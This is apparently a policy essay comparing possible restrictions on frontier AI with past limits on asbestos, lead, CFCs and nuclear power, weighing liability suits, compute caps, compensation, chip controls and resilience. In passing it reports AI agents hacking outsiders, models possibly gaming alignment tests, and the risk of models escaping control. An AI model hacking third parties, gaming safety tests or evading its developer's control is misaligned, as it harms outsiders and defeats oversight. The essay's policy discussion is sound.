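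METR had much more access when it studied a related danger, that AI might speed up AI research more than people can manage. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought the models had plausibly already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

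Other scientists could repeat a blood-lead test, but they cannot check AI data that only a company and its chosen evaluators have seen. This is a serious weakness if the evidence is to support a law. General Motors had similar control over the government's first animal tests of leaded exhaust in the 1920s. The AI evaluator METR was at least free to publish its conclusions and to say that material was missing.

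Access alone would not be enough, however. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on the tests.

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*), though he considers current models low-risk. In a late 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. In *AI as Normal Technology*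 (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt and regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

Scientists also disagreed about what caused the ozone hole, but research flights largely settled the question within weeks. Nobody has proposed a similar measurement that would settle whether a future AI system will escape control.

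Restrictions do not always require proof of harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the court let the EPA act on a significant risk, and Germany closed its nuclear reactors after an accident in Japan. But the EPA already had that authority under the Clean Air Act, and Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI models.

### Why complaints tend to produce product fixes

The harms in the lawsuits are better documented than the harms that are forecast, but they mostly lead companies to change particular features. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stricter safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) found that some chatbot companies were already changing their policies to prepare for investigations.

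In a product liability case, a plaintiff who claims a design defect usually has to identify something the company could have designed differently. Asbestos producers could not redesign their product, because the fibre itself caused the disease. An AI company can bar children from its chatbot, make it less flattering or have it end conversations about suicide, and still go on training more capable models. These changes may save lives, but they also make the product easier to defend in court.

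Companies can treat incidents with agents in the same way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a critic of Anthropic pointed to a letter in which the company told Congress that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were best explained by "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. The choice of explanation matters because a company can quickly correct a bad setting, but if the model's goals are the problem, there is a case for not deploying it at all.

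Fixes can still lead to larger changes, as catalytic converters did when they made leaded gasoline unusable in new cars. Cotra also reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety after the recent misalignment incidents. The slowdown affected the development of the models themselves, but it was voluntary and the companies can reverse it, just as the Ethyl Corporation resumed sales in 1926.

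Complaints about chatbots and children therefore seem most likely to lead to product fixes. Incidents with AI agents are more likely to lead to limits on models, especially if the incidents continue after companies say they have fixed the cause.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability, the rule that opened the way for asbestos claims, generally covers products and not services. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, most recently in seeking the dismissal of three suits over the Florida State shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argues that it is not responsible when criminals misuse factual information.

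The best-known ruling on the question partly favored the plaintiff, a mother who sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, over her son's suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let her strict liability claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Under this approach, a missing age check could count as a defect, while an argument that life is not worth living might not. Habib's family may therefore find it easier to challenge the design of ChatGPT than the philosophy in its replies.

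The ruling was also only preliminary and came from a single trial judge. Character.AI agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, and the law firm McGuireWoods notes that this left the wider legal questions open. Settlements can bring families money sooner, but they prevent appellate rulings that would bind other courts. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* concludes that courts have not adopted any general theory of what AI companies owe their users or what makes a chatbot defective.

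Two sets of cases could change that. In February 2026 a California court ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and Tech Justice Law expects its newest cases to join them. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to wait for the state courts in a separate case over the suicide of a man who had killed his mother. OpenAI may therefore face several, possibly conflicting, rulings on similar claims.

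Free speech may be the larger obstacle for plaintiffs. If the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, AEI expects most of these claims to fail unless the plaintiffs can meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. Suits against social media companies suggest a way around this. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, and that thousands of similar cases are pending. The jury's finding concerned the platforms' design rather than the content of any particular post.

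### Insurance and liability laws

Insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley and Great American were among the insurers that had asked regulators to approve their own exclusions. These exclusions are weaker evidence of danger than life insurers' refusal to cover asbestos workers, since an insurer may also refuse a risk because it has too little data to set a price.

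Insurance exclusions for AI could slow its use. A hospital or bank without cover would have to bear any losses itself or demand that the developer bear them. A large developer can probably afford to agree to this, so exclusions may hurt small developers more than large ones.

Some lawmakers are tightening liability for AI, while others are proposing to limit it. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that they are not responsible for harm because an AI system caused it autonomously. A bipartisan group of US senators wants both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, partly to deter attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would instead shield developers from some suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals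 use their systems, provided the developers disclose how the systems work. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product.

### What it would take to reach the scale of asbestos

Asbestos litigation through 2002 cost an average of roughly $96,000 per claimant, including legal expenses. OpenAI faces dozens of suits. Even at ten times the asbestos average, a hundred claims would cost less than $100 million.

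State governments can demand far more. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. It would take almost 190,000 claimants at the asbestos average to reach that sum. That sum is only about 9 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, but an AI developer that depends on investors' money might find such a bill harder to pay.

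For private claims to grow to the scale of asbestos, appeal courts would first have to accept that chatbots, or at least their designs, are products, and reject the free speech defence. Plaintiffs would also need a cheaper way to prove causation than arguing over the details of each injured person's life. Research that linked a particular design to a particular injury might provide one. Very many people would have to be injured, or a single failure by an AI agent would have to hurt thousands at once. Proof that companies had known of the danger and hidden it would expose them to punitive damages, as it did the asbestos producers. The whistleblowers whose warnings the states cite could supply some of that proof.

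Asbestos claims arrived decades after the sales, but the chatbot harms in the current suits appeared within months. A company that fixes the problem can therefore expect new claims to decline quickly.

Liability does even less to prevent catastrophes. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court to hear the case. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the disaster it risked. The agent break-ins might be suitable cases, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and experts disagree about it.

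### Ballot measures, elections and polls

Public pressure can sometimes take the place of health evidence in restricting a technology, as it did in Germany. In the United States, the clearest sign of such pressure on AI so far is opposition to the data centres used to train and run AI models. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

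Opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power or building somewhere else, without changing its models. A town that rejects a data centre takes no position on which models companies should be allowed to train, but if enough places refused, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow AI development.

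Germany's anti-nuclear movement also grew out of local disputes. However, its members feared nuclear reactors themselves, so moving a reactor elsewhere did not satisfy them. To form a similar movement, opponents of data centres would need to join with people who worry about the AI models.

The congressional elections on the same day are harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, but AI seemed to decide few votes outside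 some local races and ballot measures.

Polls show wider support for limits on the models themselves. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Later that year, in a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Neither question described what people might have to give up. Such support can fade, as it did for Germany's nuclear exit after energy prices rose sharply.

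## Phasing, compensation and substitutes in the case of AI

Polls show support for limits on AI models, but no US law yet limits how capable a model may be. Three states have passed safety laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans, report incidents or hire auditors (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A federal rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

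| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
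| US chip rule | In effect since November 19, 2026 | Licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill only | Permanent ban on superintelligence, temporary pause on advanced AI |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. It would ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Employees of several AI companies support the bill, but it faced long odds in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial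 superintelligence*). Democrats take control in January 2027, although the White House may still resist (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Companies have also held models back voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. No law required the delay, so OpenAI alone decided how long to wait.

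### What could a schedule for AI measure?

The government could tighten the lead limits in steps because refineries could count grams of lead. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. Engineers often estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ for frontier AI.

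An inspector could check the amount of computation a company reports for training against the chips it used. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they run at 40 percent of that speed during training, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to do 10²⁶ operations.

California uses its threshold only to decide who must disclose information, but a government could use a threshold as a cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

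A fixed cap on compute loosens with time because developers get more out of each operation every year, whereas a gram of lead was as poisonous in 1986 as in 1976. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the speed of this change in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They calculated the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates, and found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

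These prices are for running a model, not training one. At Epoch's rate, a job that would cost a company $100 million using today's models would cost about $8 million after one year and $0.6 million after two. A $10 million spending cap would block the job at first but allow it after about 11 months.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

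| Yearly fall in price | Cost of the $100 million job after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $31 million | $9.6 million |
| 13-fold | $7.7 million | $0.6 million |
| 24.5-fold | $4.1 million | $0.2 million |

A cap on compute would loosen more slowly than a cap on spending, because AI is getting cheaper partly because chips are. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing exponential rates, a 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI implies that the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year (13^(1/6) ≈ 1.5). The remaining factor of 8 or 9 must come from better software, smaller models and lower profit margins. Of these, better software and smaller models would loosen a cap on compute.

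The price also falls fastest for new capabilities. When a model first reaches a given score, the price drops at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later it drops at only 4.7-fold a year. A fixed cap would therefore weaken fastest against the newest capabilities, which a regulator would probably worry about most.

Training costs may fall at a different rate, but more efficient training would weaken a training cap in the same way. If developers needed two-thirds less compute each year to get the same result, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028. A regulator would have to lower the cap at the same rate to keep that capability out of reach.

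A limit on using models would eventually have to reach personal computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models anyone can download and run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

### Tradable permits and waiting periods

A government could let companies trade permits for training compute, as refineries traded lead rights. For lead, mostly the total mattered, because a gram did similar damage whichever refinery used it. The danger from AI, however, may depend on the most capable single model. AI Impacts points out that someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas one powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. Suppose a government allowed 10²⁷ operations a year and gave five companies a fifth each. If one company bought all the others' permits,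 it could train a model with five times as much compute as its own share allowed. Banking permits from year to year would have the same effect. A trading scheme for AI would therefore also need a limit on the compute used in each training run.

A schedule could also limit speed instead of size. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with proposals for legislation, including a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one.

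Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The longer waits could give safety researchers useful time. But an inspector would have to know how a company's researchers were using a model internally, which is much harder to check than the number of chips in a building.

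### What the German rule would pay

Germany's courts made the state compensate nuclear operators for certain investments they had made in reliance on earlier law and for some production rights they could no longer use, but not for all their lost profit. Under the same rule, AI companies would get much less than they have spent.

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that the largest investors plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, with about $220 billion from Amazon, up to $205 billion from Alphabet, about $170 billion from Microsoft and up to $145 billion from Meta. If Congress banned training above a certain size but let companies keep running their existing models, the compensation owed would depend on how much of the spending was for frontier training, how much value the equipment lost when put to other uses, and how long a period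 of investment the courts protected. In Germany that period was about three months.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the $740 billion that is for AI | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of that for frontier training | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Value lost when owners switch to other uses | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Protected period | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| **Compensation** | **$6 billion** | **$21 billion** | **$333 billion** |

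In the middle column, the calculation is $740 billion × 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.25, or about $21 billion. The percentages are guesses, and the low and high figures are very far apart. But even the high figure is less than half of what the four companies plan to spend in one year.

Under a strict reading of the German rule, AI companies might receive no compensation. German operators won theirs because parliament had extended the reactors' lives by law and then reversed the extension within months. The US government has encouraged companies to build data centres, for example with a July 2025 executive order to speed up permits, but it has never promised that they may train models however large. Investors have also known since at least the summer of 2026 that Congress was considering stricter rules.

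The companies hold no granted rights like the German production rights either. Tradable compute permits could create such rights, and a government that later cancelled them might owe the holders compensation. Congress avoided this problem in its 1990 programme for trading sulphur dioxide allowances by stating in the law that an allowance is not a property right.

American courts would probably award the companies less compensation than German courts would. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but a ban on a harmful use often does not count as a taking. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer after Kansas banned alcohol, although the ban cut the value of his brewery by about three quarters. Since *Penn Central* (1978), courts have also considered how far a rule upsets investors' reasonable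 expectations, which leaves some room for a claim. The companies would have a stronger case if the government seized their chips and used them itself.

Any large payment to AI companies would therefore be mainly a political choice. The German coal industry got generous terms partly because whole mining districts stood to lose. AI has less local support, because data centres employ few people once built and many towns do not want them. Shareholders in AI companies are a larger group, and a pause could cause their shares to fall sharply.

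### Narrow AI and existing models as substitutes

Some of what people want from frontier AI could come from narrow systems that do one job, such as predicting protein shapes, or from general models that give advice but cannot act on their own. Both would suit customers with a well-defined task, but they would be poor substitutes for a system that could do most of an employee's job. Investors are paying largely for the prospect of such systems.

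The models that people already use may be a better substitute for more capable ones. Roodman and Bye estimate that scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. If a government stopped companies from training more capable models, users would keep the models they had, and prices would probably go on falling for a while. That would be a smaller change than drivers and refrigerator owners faced. In this respect a cap on new models would resemble Switzerland's ban on new reactors, which took nothing away from people already using nuclear electricity.

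But existing models still leave much of the demand unmet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which the group gave six models, including the two most capable on its index, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but nobody has established whether that requires much more capable general models. If it does, people who are ill now have no good substitute for them. If narrow systems could do most of the work, a restriction would harm patients much less.

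A general model that only gives advice is also easy to convert into one that acts, since a programmer can connect it to other software. Glass fibre, by contrast, does not turn into asbestos. Sanders and Casar seem to have anticipated this problem, since their definition of superintelligence includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. This wording closes the loophole but brings more ordinary products within reach of the ban.

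### Who might gain from strict rules

Strict rules could help large AI companies by burdening their smaller competitors. Ojha observes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that large labs can hire lawyers, auditors and former regulators to deal with safety rules, while smaller labs struggle with the cost.

A common limit might also save the leading companies money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Much of that money goes to keeping up with rivals. If the limit applied to all of them, each could spend less on training without falling behind.

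However, a cap could also reduce their income. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium when they first reach a new level of performance, before competition drives the price down. A company that could not release better models would lose that premium while the prices of its existing products fell every month. It is unclear which effect would be larger, but chip makers would more clearly lose.

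DuPont supported international limits on CFCs while opposing limits that applied only to American companies. Amodei similarly wants the law to require a wait several times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress suggests that the company also wants protection from strict rules. Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model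 escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI and require outside evaluators to check models. But Anthropic's draft sets no standards for those evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

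Judges would also not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators when deciding whether to block a model. The draft would require them to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving the model in use could cause harm. Hashim does say the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and AI that automates AI research.

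A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies for Congress to act on, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The draft looks more like the chemical industry's 2016 request for uniform federal rules to replace state ones than like DuPont's support for CFC limits. It would also place a heavy burden of proof on the government. EPA failed to meet such a burden for asbestos in 1991, even though the evidence was much stronger than any yet available for catastrophic risk from AI.

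AI companies also lack the kind of investment that led large refiners to defend the lead limits in 1982. They have spent most of their money on making models more capable, and none of the leading ones seems to have a major product that depends on a restriction. Until one does, their support for strict rules will probably remain fragile.

### Model weights are easier to keep than reactors

A company that closes a reactor has to dismantle it, and rebuilding it would take years. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the parameter values that training produced. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. A company that withdrew a model could keep the weights and restore the model as soon as the law changed.

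The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. To succeed, it would have to be sure that nobody had kept or stolen a copy. Open models are practically impossible to recall because people in many countries have already downloaded the weights.

A halt on new training would also leave the chips and data centres in place, since companies would still need them to run existing models. If the halt ended, companies could resume training much faster than a German utility could restart a reactor. Taiwan is a closer comparison, because its state utility still has a closed plant it could refurbish.

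Stopping a company from training a model should be easier than withdrawing the model later, because before training there are no weights to copy. A restriction on AI would therefore have to start early to be hard to undo. The limits on lead and CFCs, by contrast, began when the products were already used almost everywhere.

Banning sales would not necessarily slow AI development. Limits on use held back nuclear power, but AI Impacts is very uncertain whether they would hold back AI, since a company might make its models much more powerful while hardly selling them.

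### Chips, China and a Montreal-style agreement

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, but he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risks very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

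The Montreal Protocol overcame a similar problem by banning its members from trading CFCs with countries that had not joined. Advanced chips could give an AI agreement comparable leverage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

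A country could escape the protocol's trade limits by joining the treaty, and poorer members also got money. Current American chip rules, by contrast, do not let China regain access to the best chips by agreeing to limit its AI. The United States could make that offer, perhaps for chips in data centres that inspectors could visit. But it would be giving a rival more computing power in return for a promise that China might be able to break once it had the chips.

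Smuggling would also be a problem, as it was with CFCs. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that about $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips. If they were all as fast as an H100 and one company had them in one place, the company could use them to do 10²⁶ operations in about a month. They probably went to many buyers, but even a small amount of smuggling relative to the industry's spending could supply enough chips for a frontier-sized training run.

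Unlike illegal CFC-11 production, training a model releases no gas that monitoring stations could trace. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but AI Impacts warns that it may be hard to tell whether the computers inside are training an AI or updating a search engine. An agreement would therefore need inspectors on site or monitoring equipment in the chips.

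In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that any such regime could last. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, because the basic methods are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat controls on AI.

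Their argument seems too strong for chips, which are physical, expensive and hard to make. China's shortage of them limits how many large models its companies can train and how widely they can run them. But those companies still follow closely behind, so chip controls alone would probably gain months rather than the years Lifland thinks necessary. A Montreal-style agreement would need China's consent, which China has less reason to give while it is trying to catch up.

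### Restraint or resilience

AI Impacts thinks the most important lesson for AI from its cases is the power of social norms. It argues that the world would be much safer if people thought building AI in defiance of the rules was as villainous as building an unauthorised reactor. But it has doubts, because scientists made geoengineering taboo while the field was small, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. Regulators would also find it harder to draw clear boundaries around AI than around a power plant.

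AI Impacts' comparison of AI with nuclear power depends partly on whether powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that governments can track. Today's spending suggests that training frontier models does need them, although cheaper methods could change that. AI Impacts also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Its main doubt about the historical cases was that nobody may have stood to gain much from ignoring the restraints, whereas some companies clearly stand to gain much from ignoring restraints on AI.

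In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas names several conditions that seem to have helped countries give up technologies on their own. Development was slow and its payoff uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way. One institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were weak or absent for AI. Public dislike of AI has grown since then, but several companies now compete to build frontier models, and they earn large revenues from each generation.

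Maas still thinks restraint deserves study as a backup. He suggests that law could influence which hardware investors fund, because early investments can determine what researchers pursue for decades. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived late because money and attention had gone to a different approach.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have less confidence in holding the technology back. They expect that capable models will remain widely available and that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society. They think slowing AI can provide valuable time, but that preserving existing institutions should not become a goal in itself. They want to reform those institutions and make society better able to withstand and recover from harm. For example, governments could help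 hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software, and suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Resilience is politically easier than a ban because it does not require companies to give up anything they want to sell, so it avoids most of the commercial pressure that defeated earlier restrictions. But it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has been bad at providing both. It is also better suited to defending against people who misuse AI than against a system that nobody can control. For uncontrollable systems, Kapoor and colleagues rely on a wider set of defences that includes alignment.
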